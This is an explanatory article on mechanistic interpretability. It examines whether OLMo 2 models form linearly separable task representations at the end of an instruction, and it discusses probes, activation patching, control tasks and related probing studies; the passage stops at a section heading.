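# Linear separability of task representations formed after a transformer reads an instruction

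## How a transformer reads an instruction, and what linear separability means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text and scores every possible next word or word fragment. People often give such a model an instruction followed by the item it applies to, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." and then an adjective. The same adjective needs a different answer when the instruction asks for its comparative form, so somewhere in the network the task must affect how the model processes the item. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the computations inside neural networks, want to know where the model forms a representation of the task and how the rest of the network uses it.

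Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that a linear classifier could identify the task with over 98% accuracy from a small open model's internal state at the end of the instruction. However, the effects of such states at different layers did not simply add up. Both results can hold for the same model because later layers can use linearly separable information in nonlinear ways.

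### From text to next-token scores

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. In the prompts that Bigoulaeva and colleagues used, the last token of the instruction, called the end-of-instruction token, is always a punctuation mark, here the full stop after "antonym". The text after it is the query, for instance the adjective "hot".

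The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The study uses OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes this model family in detail. The model with about one billion parameters has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, while the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

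Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. Its attention heads work in parallel, with 16 per layer in the smaller model. For the current token, a head computes a match score with every token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens' states. The second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix.

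Both blocks add to the existing state and do not replace it. If x is the state that enters an OLMo 2 layer, the layer computes

m = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))
h = m + RMSNorm(MLP(m))

and passes h on. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, with learned adjustments. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total for a token its residual stream: at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier blocks have added.

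After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but the answer depends on the logits at the end of the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, "cold" should have the highest logit there.

### Why the state at the full stop cannot depend on the query

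OLMo 2 is a decoder-only transformer, so each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. A causal mask enforces this by setting the match score of every later token to minus infinity before the attention head turns scores into weights, which gives those tokens a weight of zero. The output of masked attention for tokens 1 to t therefore depends only on the inputs for tokens 1 to t (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*).

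The same holds for the whole network. A token's initial vector does not depend on later text. If the states entering a layer for all tokens up to t depend only on the text up to t, then so do the states leaving it, because the mask blocks attention to later tokens and the MLP and normalisation process each token separately. The same argument applies to every later layer.

Now let t be the position of the full stop. The hidden states at the full stop are the same whether the next word is "hot" or "narrow", so the model must have computed any task information in them from the instruction alone.

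Bigoulaeva and colleagues asked whether a model processes an instruction eagerly, forming a compact representation before it deals with the query, or just in time, together with the query or after it. The mask only partly determines which happens, because a head at the query can attend to the full stop but also to "antonym" or any other word of the instruction. A model could form a good task state at the full stop and still work out the task again from the other words. "Before" refers to dependence, not clock time, since hardware usually processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, layer by layer.

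"Early" can mean early in the text or early in the stack of layers. The difference matters because attention combines states at equal depth. In layer 11, for example, a query token draws on the state that the full stop had after layer 10. If the task becomes identifiable at the full stop only after layer 10 of 16, the information is early in the text and independent of the query, but the query tokens have six layers left to use it. No later token can draw on the full stop's state after layer 16. A classifier might still identify the task from that state, but the model cannot use that state to compute the answer.

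### Base, SFT and DPO models

The study compares three versions of each OLMo 2 model, all with the same architecture. The base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of mostly web text. The SFT model is the base model after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Walsh and colleagues used 866,138 prompts for the 1B model at this stage and 939,104 for the 7B model. The DPO model is the SFT model after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the response that a judge (here GPT-4o) rated higher of two responses to the same prompt. The developers then added reinforcement learning, which the study does not cover.

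These base models had already trained on many instructions with answers. Their pretraining ended with a short phase on higher-quality data, and about 17% of the 50-billion-token mix for that phase came from FLAN, a collection of instruction data. If a base model forms a task state, that does not show that ordinary web text is enough to produce one.

### Linear separability

Two tasks are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate all the hidden states of one task from all those of the other. This means there is a vector w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for every state h from the first task and negative for every state h from the second. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 2,048.

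If each hidden state had only two numbers, two wordings of the antonym instruction might give (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two wordings of the comparative instruction might give (1, 2) and (0, 1). With w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is the first number minus the second, minus 0.5. Both antonym states score 1.5 and both comparative states score −1.5, so the sign of the score shows which task the instruction describes.

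With more than two tasks, each task k has its own linear score, w_k·h + b_k, and the task with the largest score is chosen. For example, a third instruction might ask for the typical colour of an animal and give the state (−1, −2). The antonym score could be the first number, the comparative score the second, and the colour score one minus their sum. The state (3, 1) then scores 3, 1 and −3, so antonym is chosen. The state (1, 2) scores 1, 2 and −2, so comparative is chosen. The state (−1, −2) scores −1, −2 and 4, so colour is chosen. The border between any two tasks lies where their scores are equal, and is again flat.

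Some arrangements cannot be separated this way. For example, no flat boundary separates a class at (0, 0) and (1, 1) from a class at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and a linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the score there would have to be both positive and negative. Separation is easy in a space with many dimensions, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 points in general position however they are labeled. Separating a small set of known states therefore means little, and the useful test is whether the boundary also works for new states.

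### Probes

Researchers usually look for such a boundary with a linear probe. In probing, a researcher trains a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The model stays fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives a linear probe's prediction as g(Wh + b), where h is the representation. The researcher fits W and b on labelled representations, and g turns the resulting scores into a label. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that no linear function can extract.

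Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In the networks they tested, linear separability rose steadily with depth. They attributed this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. There is no reason to expect the same for tasks in a language model, because training requires the top layer at the full stop to predict the next token, not to keep the task easy to read.

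A claim of linear separability also needs a stated scope. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such claims become testable only when they specify the model, the location of the representation, the feature and the data. A testable version of "OLMo 2 represents tasks linearly", for example, would name the 1B SFT model, one layer at the end-of-instruction token, the labels "antonym" and "comparative", and a particular set of rewordings.

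### Activation patching

Activation patching, unlike probing, changes the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a destination prompt while overwriting chosen states with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes.

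For instructions, Bigoulaeva and colleagues used the complete prompt as the source. The destination prompt replaced the instruction with a filler token and kept the same query. They copied the state at the end-of-instruction token over the filler token's state at the same layer and checked whether the right answer moved up in the model's ranking. Their main measure was the reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the answer's position, so an answer that climbs from twentieth place to second goes from 0.05 to 0.5. They also recorded the answer's logit but relied on it less, because a copied state with very large values can raise the logits of all tokens.

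Copying a state from an intact prompt into a deficient one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the deficient prompt into the intact one tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using the example of a component C that is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still wrong, but restoring both brings back the output. Someone who restored one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though damaging either one is enough to break the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and of deficient prompt can also change the conclusion.

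### Readable does not mean linearly used

A small example shows why a successful linear probe doesn't establish whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Let the task t be 0 or 1, and let the query x be a number. Task 0 is to return x, and task 1 is to return −x. The network's state contains both t and x.

Reading the task from this state is trivial: t − 0.5 is negative for task 0 and positive for task 1. Now try to produce the answer with a linear function, ax + bt + c, for x = 1 and x = −1. It has to satisfy four equations:

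- task 0, x = 1: a + c = 1
- task 0, x = −1: −a + c = −1
- task 1, x = 1: a + b + c = −1
- task 1, x = −1: −a + b + c = 1

Adding the first and last equations gives b + 2c = 2, but adding the middle two gives b + 2c = −2, so no choice of a, b and c satisfies both.

Four simple nonlinear units are enough. Write R(z) for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let M be a number at least as large as any |x| that can occur. The output is

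R(x − Mt) − R(−x − Mt) + R(−x − M(1 − t)) − R(x − M(1 − t)).

With M = 1, the four cases come out as follows.

| t | x | R(x − t) | R(−x − t) | R(−x − 1 + t) | R(x − 1 + t) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula works for every x between −M and M. When t = 0, the last two units receive −x − M and x − M. Neither input can be positive, so both units are off, and the first two give R(x) − R(−x) = x. When t = 1, the first two are off and the last two give R(−x) − R(x) = −x.

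The task value t switches off one pair of units and leaves the other pair to process the query, so it doesn't add a fixed amount to the output. Changing t from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 2 when x = 1 and raises it by 2 when x = −1. The average effect over both queries is zero, although changing t changes the answer both times. Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that the states at the end of an instruction, which they call circuit selectors, play a similar role. The example shows only that such a mechanism is possible. OLMo 2's MLP blocks use a smoother function than ReLU, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do anything similar.

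The same kind of reversal can make a linear probe inaccurate. Lee and colleagues recount work by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes identified whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so the colour depends on ownership and turn just as the output above depends on x and t.

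### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, and the weak form covers only some. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

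Researchers use the term "linear representation hypothesis" in different ways. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats it as the claim that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates that claim from a second one, that a linear function can recover each feature from the sum. Linear probes provide evidence about the second claim. The most important distinction for instructions is the one Lee and colleagues make between forming a representation and using it. They count probing as evidence about formation only.

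Each transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, but this does not make the whole computation linear. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a deeply linear structure, although they worked mainly with small models that had no MLP blocks. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additions guarantee very little. If a researcher adds a vector to the state at one layer, every later block receives a different input and, because the MLPs and the normalisation are nonlinear, may add something quite different. The final state is then not the old one plus the added vector, or plus any simple function of that vector.

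Bigoulaeva and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the scope of the hypothesis. Their probe could tell the tasks apart, so the hypothesis still holds as a claim that linearly separable task representations form. But when they copied states at several layers together, the effect was not simply the sum of the effects of copying each one alone. This casts doubt on the assumption, often made alongside the hypothesis, that representations a linear probe can read also have additive effects.

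## A linear probe at the end of the instruction, and the controls it needs

Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained their probe on hidden states from the base, SFT and DPO versions of the 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models. They chose this family because comparing the versions shows what each training stage changed. They used eight tasks. Four form two pairs, where both tasks in a pair take the same queries but need different answers. The other four come from BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks for language models.

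| Task | Query | Answer the instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | an adjective | its comparative form |
| Antonym | an adjective | its antonym |
| Colour | an animal | its most typical colour |
| Can fly | an animal | "yes" or "no" |
| Metaphor | a metaphor and an interpretation of it | Y or N |
| Implicatures | an exchange between two speakers | Y or N |
| Object counting | a sentence that lists objects | a digit |
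| Snarks | two statements | the letter of the sarcastic one |

The researchers also checked whether the models could follow these instructions, since a model that cannot do a task may not represent it either. Their more lenient measure counted any answer of the right type, so a wrong colour still counted as following the colour instruction. By that measure, most models followed most instructions more than half the time.

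The researchers used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write 200 rephrasings of each instruction, which they then checked by hand. They told the model to vary syntax, style and complexity while keeping the essential meaning, but did not tell it to avoid the original's key words. They then extracted the hidden states at the end-of-instruction token, which they call instruction vectors, and trained a linear probe on some of them to identify the task. On the rest, the probe's accuracy was over 98% for every task. The base models' states were also separable, so the researchers concluded that post-training does not create this property.

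They describe the states as "linearly separable according to task semantics". The probe is good evidence that the states are separable, but weaker evidence that meaning separates them, because rephrasings of one instruction also tend to share vocabulary.

### Why two tasks overlap in the plot

The study also includes a two-dimensional plot of the states, in which most tasks form distinct clusters but the comparative and antonym tasks overlap. The researchers made it with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that looks for directions along which classes lie far apart compared with their internal spread. For a direction w, it computes

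(wᵀBw) / (wᵀWw),

where the matrix B describes how far the class averages lie from one another and W describes how much the states vary within each class. The first LDA direction makes this ratio as large as possible. Each later direction does the same with what the earlier ones leave over. Eight averages span at most seven dimensions, so LDA on eight tasks gives at most seven useful directions, and a flat plot shows two of them.

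A small example shows how much a plot can hide. Suppose four tasks have average states at these points:

- colour: (10, 0, 0)
- object counting: (0, 10, 0)
- comparative: (0, 0, 1)
- antonym: (0, 0, −1)

Suppose also that each number varies by at most 0.5 around its average. LDA's first two directions capture the large differences in the first two numbers. In the plot, comparative and antonym overlap at (0, 0), yet the sign of the third number separates them without error.

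If a line separates two clusters in an LDA plot, a hyperplane separates them in the full space, because each coordinate of the plot is a linear function of the full state. Clusters that overlap in the plot may still be separable along another direction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues contrast their plot with earlier work on prompts with examples, where task clusters were separable in t-SNE plots. Because t-SNE is nonlinear, clean clusters in those plots do not show that a hyperplane separates the original states.

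### 1,600 points in 2,048 dimensions

Two hundred wordings of each of eight instructions give 1,600 states, each with 2,048 numbers in the 1B model. A linear score w·h + b therefore has 2,049 adjustable parameters, while fixing its value at every state imposes only 1,600 linear equations. Unless the states satisfy an exact linear relation, these equations have a solution whatever the values are. So even if each wording were given one of the eight labels at random, eight linear scores could still reproduce every label.

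Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far this freedom extends. There are 2^p ways to divide p points into two classes. If the points are in general position, a flat boundary through the origin of an N-dimensional space can produce

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

of them. Allowing an offset b is equivalent to adding a dimension, so N is 3 for points in a plane. Four points in a plane, with no three on a line, give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible divisions. For the corners of a square, the two missing divisions are those that put opposite corners in the same class.

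For the 1B model, N is 2,049, so the formula gives all 2^p divisions as linearly separable for up to 2,049 points. Beyond that, the separable share stays close to one and then falls abruptly. An approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives about 99.9% of divisions at 3,900 points, half at 4,098 and about 0.1% at 4,300. The 1,600 states are far below the range where the share falls, and that range is even higher for the 7B model, which has 4,096 dimensions.

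The surplus of dimensions also affects the LDA plot. With 1,600 states in eight classes, the within-class spread W covers at most 1,592 dimensions. If Bigoulaeva and colleagues applied LDA to the states of a single layer of the 1B model, at least 456 directions had no within-class spread, so the denominator of the LDA ratio was zero there. Software needs an extra rule for such directions. They do not report which rule they used, and the choice can change how much the clusters overlap.

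The informative result is therefore the accuracy on held-out states, where a probe that had only memorised random labels would be right about one time in eight.

*To See or To Please* (2026) compares probe accuracy on random and real labels in three models that process both images and text. With randomly assigned binary labels for 1,000 hidden states from each model, average accuracy on held-out states was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer exceeded 53%. With real labels, which marked whether the model had received the original image or a blank or noisy one, accuracy was at least 99%. These probes first compressed each state to 128 numbers, which limits memorisation, but no probe can predict random labels on new items better than chance.

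### What the study leaves unreported

Bigoulaeva and colleagues do not report the layer they probed, how they split the data, the classifier's settings, its score with random labels, or how well a classifier could do from the words alone.

The layer matters because every full stop has the same vector before the first layer, so a probe there could do no better than chance unless the final punctuation differed between tasks. The original instruction for the snarks task ends in a colon, for example, and a rephrasing might end in a question mark. Accuracy must therefore rise somewhere between the first layer and the last, and the earlier it rises, the more layers can still use the information.

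The data split matters because GPT-5-nano received a single prompt asking for 200 versions of each instruction. Some of those versions are probably near-duplicates, so a random split would put wordings very similar to the test wordings into the training set.

A score with random labels would add little, since the test states were held out. The lack of a word baseline is a more serious problem, because held-out wordings can share the word "antonym" with the training wordings.

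### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who used probes to study grammar faced a similar problem. John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe can learn as well as on what the representation contains. They proposed comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task that gives the same inputs random labels.

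Suppose the real task is to tag each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The control task picks a random tag for each distinct word and keeps it everywhere, so "love" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get this right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Since words recur, it can succeed on new sentences too, unlike a probe trained on labels drawn afresh for every item. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

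selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy in predicting part-of-speech tags, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure because a control task does not resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but it has only one tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing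 with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse even if it is eventually accurate.

A similar control task for the eight instructions could label each wording by an irrelevant verb, such as "state", "give" or "name". If a probe predicted the verb as accurately as the task, the 98% accuracy would not be evidence of anything special about tasks.

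The guide Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe* treats selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure in the representation. If random labels reduced the OLMo 2 probe to one correct answer in eight, its selectivity would be about 0.86. Even then, the structure could reflect which words the instruction contained rather than what it meant. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen test questions during training, therefore calls for two controls: random labels, and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets of texts.

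### Words that give the task away

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* describes linear probes that identified a sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy from a language model's last-layer state at the full stop. A simple mechanism could carry this information to the full stop. An attention head that gave equal weight to every earlier token would add an average of vectors derived from those tokens to the state at the full stop. A linear probe could find "antonym" or "comparative" in that average even if the model had no representation of what it was supposed to do.

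The shared queries in the two task pairs do not help with this. They rule out the adjectives or animals as an explanation for differences in the model's answers, but the state at the full stop cannot depend on the query. For the probe, the two adjective tasks differ only in their instructions, and the original versions of these differ only after the shared opening "Given an adjective, state its". Other studies have the same overlap between word and task. For example, every prompt template in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) contains a keyword of its task, such as "antonym" or "capital".

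Classifiers that use only the text can do surprisingly well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) compared them with hidden-state probes at sorting questions into six levels of difficulty, where guessing gives 16.7% accuracy. The probes reached 90%. A classifier using word counts weighted by rarity reached 73%, so its gain over guessing was about three-quarters of the probes' gain. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified steps in written reasoning. Its text-only classifier slightly outperformed the hidden-state probe on one type of step, because people and models tend to introduce that step with stock phrases.

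A probe's reliance on wording may show only when the wording changes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. With middle-layer states from Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, accuracy was 99.7% on data like the training data and 38.4% on other data. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

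With the eight instructions, a word count would probably also score close to 100% on a random split, since few wordings of the antonym task would fit the colour task. A probe that responded to meaning could hardly score higher, so the comparison would be uninformative. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists another useful control, which is to probe the same model before any training. Even a transformer with random weights passes some information about earlier words to the full stop, so the probe's score on it shows how much separation arises without learning.

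### A perfect probe for a doubtful label

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a case in which the label and the form of the prompt coincided completely. They tested whether a model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. Abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations. As is common, they took each type from a different dataset: 250 deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive from αNLI. The model was Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

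Linear probes were trained at each layer on the hidden state at the last input token. Their accuracy under five-fold cross-validation, which tests every item with a probe trained on other items, rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32. The three groups also formed well-separated clusters. A probe for the dataset of origin had to score 100% as well, because the deductive problems were exactly the LogiQA problems.

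The researchers then looked for differences in format and found that αNLI problems offer two possible answers, while problems in the other two datasets offer four. Without αNLI, a probe could still separate the remaining two datasets almost perfectly, so differences in vocabulary, syntax and subject matter were enough to tell them apart. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted each hidden state from the dataset of origin, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from the state and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the chance level of 33.3%.

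Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation, but their control can't establish this because one of its three format features, the dataset of origin, was identical to the label. Regressing out that feature almost exactly subtracts each group's average state from its members, which leaves all three groups with the same average. When groups have equal averages and equal sizes, the best weights for their logistic regression probe are all zero, so the probe can only guess. Its accuracy would have fallen in the same way if the model had represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version without the dataset label to future work.

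Their check of the number of options also understates the accuracy possible from this number alone. They report 33.3%, but a classifier could reach 66.7% (500 of 750) by labeling all two-option problems abductive and all four-option problems deductive.

Two other tests support their conclusion but do not settle it. When they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, it matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. They also added the difference between two group averages to the model's hidden states, on at most 15 problems it had previously got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% when they added random vectors of the same size (p = 0.286). The study shows that a probe can score 100% when its label cannot be told apart from the source of the prompts, but not that Qwen3-14B lacks a representation of reasoning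 type.

If two labels always agree in the data, no analysis can fully separate them, so the researcher has to find cases where they differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game for this purpose. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth if an ally asks for the bit and give the opposite value if a rival asks. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could be detecting either one.

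Jayabahu measured how well the probes ranked prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly reversed. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, the ally-trained probe for the true bit scored 0.006 at the last layer on prompts from rivals. This near-perfect reversal is what one would expect if the probe followed the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be read from the activations. The second probe had about twice as much training data, but the first probe's reversal matters most here, and no test on allies could have revealed it.

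### Training on some wordings and testing on others

For instructions, the corresponding step is to separate the task from its key words. The training instructions for two of the tasks could always contain "antonym" and "comparative" respectively, while the test instructions ask for "a word that means the reverse" or "the form that says one thing has more of the quality". A harder test would include the wrong key word, as in "Do not give the antonym; state the comparative form." If the model follows instructions in both English and German, the researcher could also train the probe on English instructions and test it on German ones, where the usual word for an opposite is "Gegenteil". Bigoulaeva and colleagues report none of these tests.

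Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, held out wordings in this way, but trained the probe to predict whether someone sharing something they have made wants recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair open differently but end identically, for instance by saying that a birdhouse now works. Each intention had eight wordings, and 60 objects gave 120 messages. The probe used the hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct just before its reply. Kwon trained it on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each pair had been held out.

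A word-count classifier scored 48% on the unseen wordings, which is chance. The probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24, while probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 61%. When the wording deliberately gave the answer away, the probe scored 100% at every layer. In the original design, only the messages whose writers wanted criticism contained an explicit request, which the probe might have detected instead. When both kinds of message contained an explicit request, the probe still scored 90–100% across four models, although the word-count classifier reached 69%. Probes on the base versions of two models scored 99% in the original design, so this distinction was also present before instruction tuning.

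This is better evidence for meaning than a random split can give, but a word count is a weak baseline on unseen wordings because it treats "blunt" and "harsh" as unrelated. A language model's initial vectors for such words may already be similar, so an average of those vectors would be a more demanding baseline. Kwon also takes the rise in accuracy with depth as a sign that the model computes the intention, reasoning that surface wording would be readable from the earliest layer. But Sahoo and colleagues' probe rose from near chance to 100% even though its label matched the dataset of origin exactly, so a rise with depth does not rule out surface features. The eight pairs of wordings also test only a choice between two intentions, which is a much smaller problem than telling eight tasks apart.

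*Structured but Silent* (2026) comes closer to the version with misleading key words. It uses probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, such as which source of information the model needs, and tests them on 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted the disguised capability with 79% accuracy, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or on sentence vectors from a separate text model. The hidden states have a clear advantage, but the probes' accuracy is far below the near-perfect scores that probes reach on ordinary splits.

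There is evidence across languages for tasks that a model infers from examples. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) studied translation using function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of selected attention heads. A vector from prompts that translated English into one language also raised the rank of correct translations into other languages. This varies the language of the answer, not of an instruction, so it does not replace the English-to-German test. Results for changes of format are less encouraging. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors from Llama 3.1 70B clustered by prompt format rather than by concept. Vectors summed from a different set of heads, chosen because their outputs tracked the concept, did cluster by concept across formats.

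## Other probing studies: which instructions separate, and at which layers

Six other studies have looked for instructions, or something close to them, in hidden states. They are hard to compare with one another, or with the probe that Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained, because researchers use "task" for different labels. Suppose a prompt asks for a product description without the word "cheap". A probe might predict which instruction the model received, for example this one or a request to include the word. It might predict a kind of constraint that many instructions share, here excluding a word. Or it might predict compliance, meaning whether the description avoids the word. A model can represent an instruction and still fail to follow it, so a probe that succeeds with one label may fail with another.

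### Instructions that differ by a sentence or a few words

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models the same questions with and without one sentence before the question: "Think step by step and show all your reasoning before giving the final answer." The sentence adds 15 tokens. The questions came from three public test sets covering common sense, school mathematics and academic subjects.

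The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after the question, and fitted a support vector machine (SVM) at each layer. An SVM finds the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between two classes. They set the penalty for errors high enough to effectively require perfect separation, and called two sets of states linearly separable if the SVM classified every state correctly. Accuracy rose to 100% with depth, more steeply than when they used the same method to separate scientific abstracts by field.

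This procedure does not test the hyperplane on new states, but there were too many states for the number of dimensions alone to explain a perfect fit. The smallest test set has 8,792 questions, or 17,584 states, and the largest model's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane in that space can produce half of all possible labellings of 10,242 points, but almost none of those of 17,584 points. The perfect fit therefore reflects a systematic difference between the two sets of prompts.

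The cause of the difference is less clear, because Saglam and colleagues compared only prompts with and without the instruction. Attention may have carried a trace of the 15 extra tokens to the end of the prompt, whatever the sentence asked for. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the other prompts would help test this. For the scientific abstracts, they did test the role of vocabulary, by masking the rarer words. Most pairs of fields remained highly separable up to a masking threshold of 50–60%, but computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at 10%. They also added the difference between two groups' average states to the final token, and the models began to reason step by step without being told to. They call this preliminary causal evidence.

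Zhang and Rayz (2026), in *From Execution to Education*, compared more closely matched instructions. They asked two models to rewrite 2,520 programming exercises in four ways: harder, easier, or at a higher or lower level of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks six kinds of thinking from remembering to creating. The "harder" and "easier" prompts share a template and differ in only a few words. The models were Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, a general model, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which specialises in code. Both have 48 layers.

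Instead of training a classifier, they computed Fisher's discriminant ratio, a two-class relative of the LDA ratio:

F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two classes and σ₁² and σ₂² their variances. In the general model, the ratio peaked at layer 29 for harder against easier (0.0303) and at layer 28 for the two Bloom instructions (0.0224). In the coding model, it peaked at layer 28 for difficulty (0.0108) and at layer 36 for the Bloom instructions.

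These ratios are very small. If a single normally distributed number had equal variance in both classes and a ratio of 0.03, the class averages would be a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and the best cut-off would classify about 55% of examples correctly. The instructions could still be easy to separate, because a linear probe can combine many weak directions. A hundred independent directions of this strength would allow 89% accuracy. The ratio can help locate a peak, but it does not show how accurate a probe would be there.

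The small ratios also imply that the hidden states must come from a token after the start of the exercise. Zhang and Rayz describe the position as the last instruction token, but their template puts the request before the exercise. All 2,520 prompts of one kind are identical up to the exercise, so the causal mask makes their hidden states identical up to there too. At any of those tokens, the variance within each class would be zero and the ratio infinite. As with the step-by-step sentence, the result shows that a trace of the instruction persists once the model has begun to read the query, but it does not isolate what the model had computed before then.

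The same experiment shows that a model can register an instruction without following it. The general model reached the target range in 79.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a higher Bloom level, but in only 29.2% when it asked for a lower one, as judged by another language model. The coding model's rates were 63.4% for higher levels and 25.1% for lower ones.

### Does a relevant instruction make the query easier to classify?

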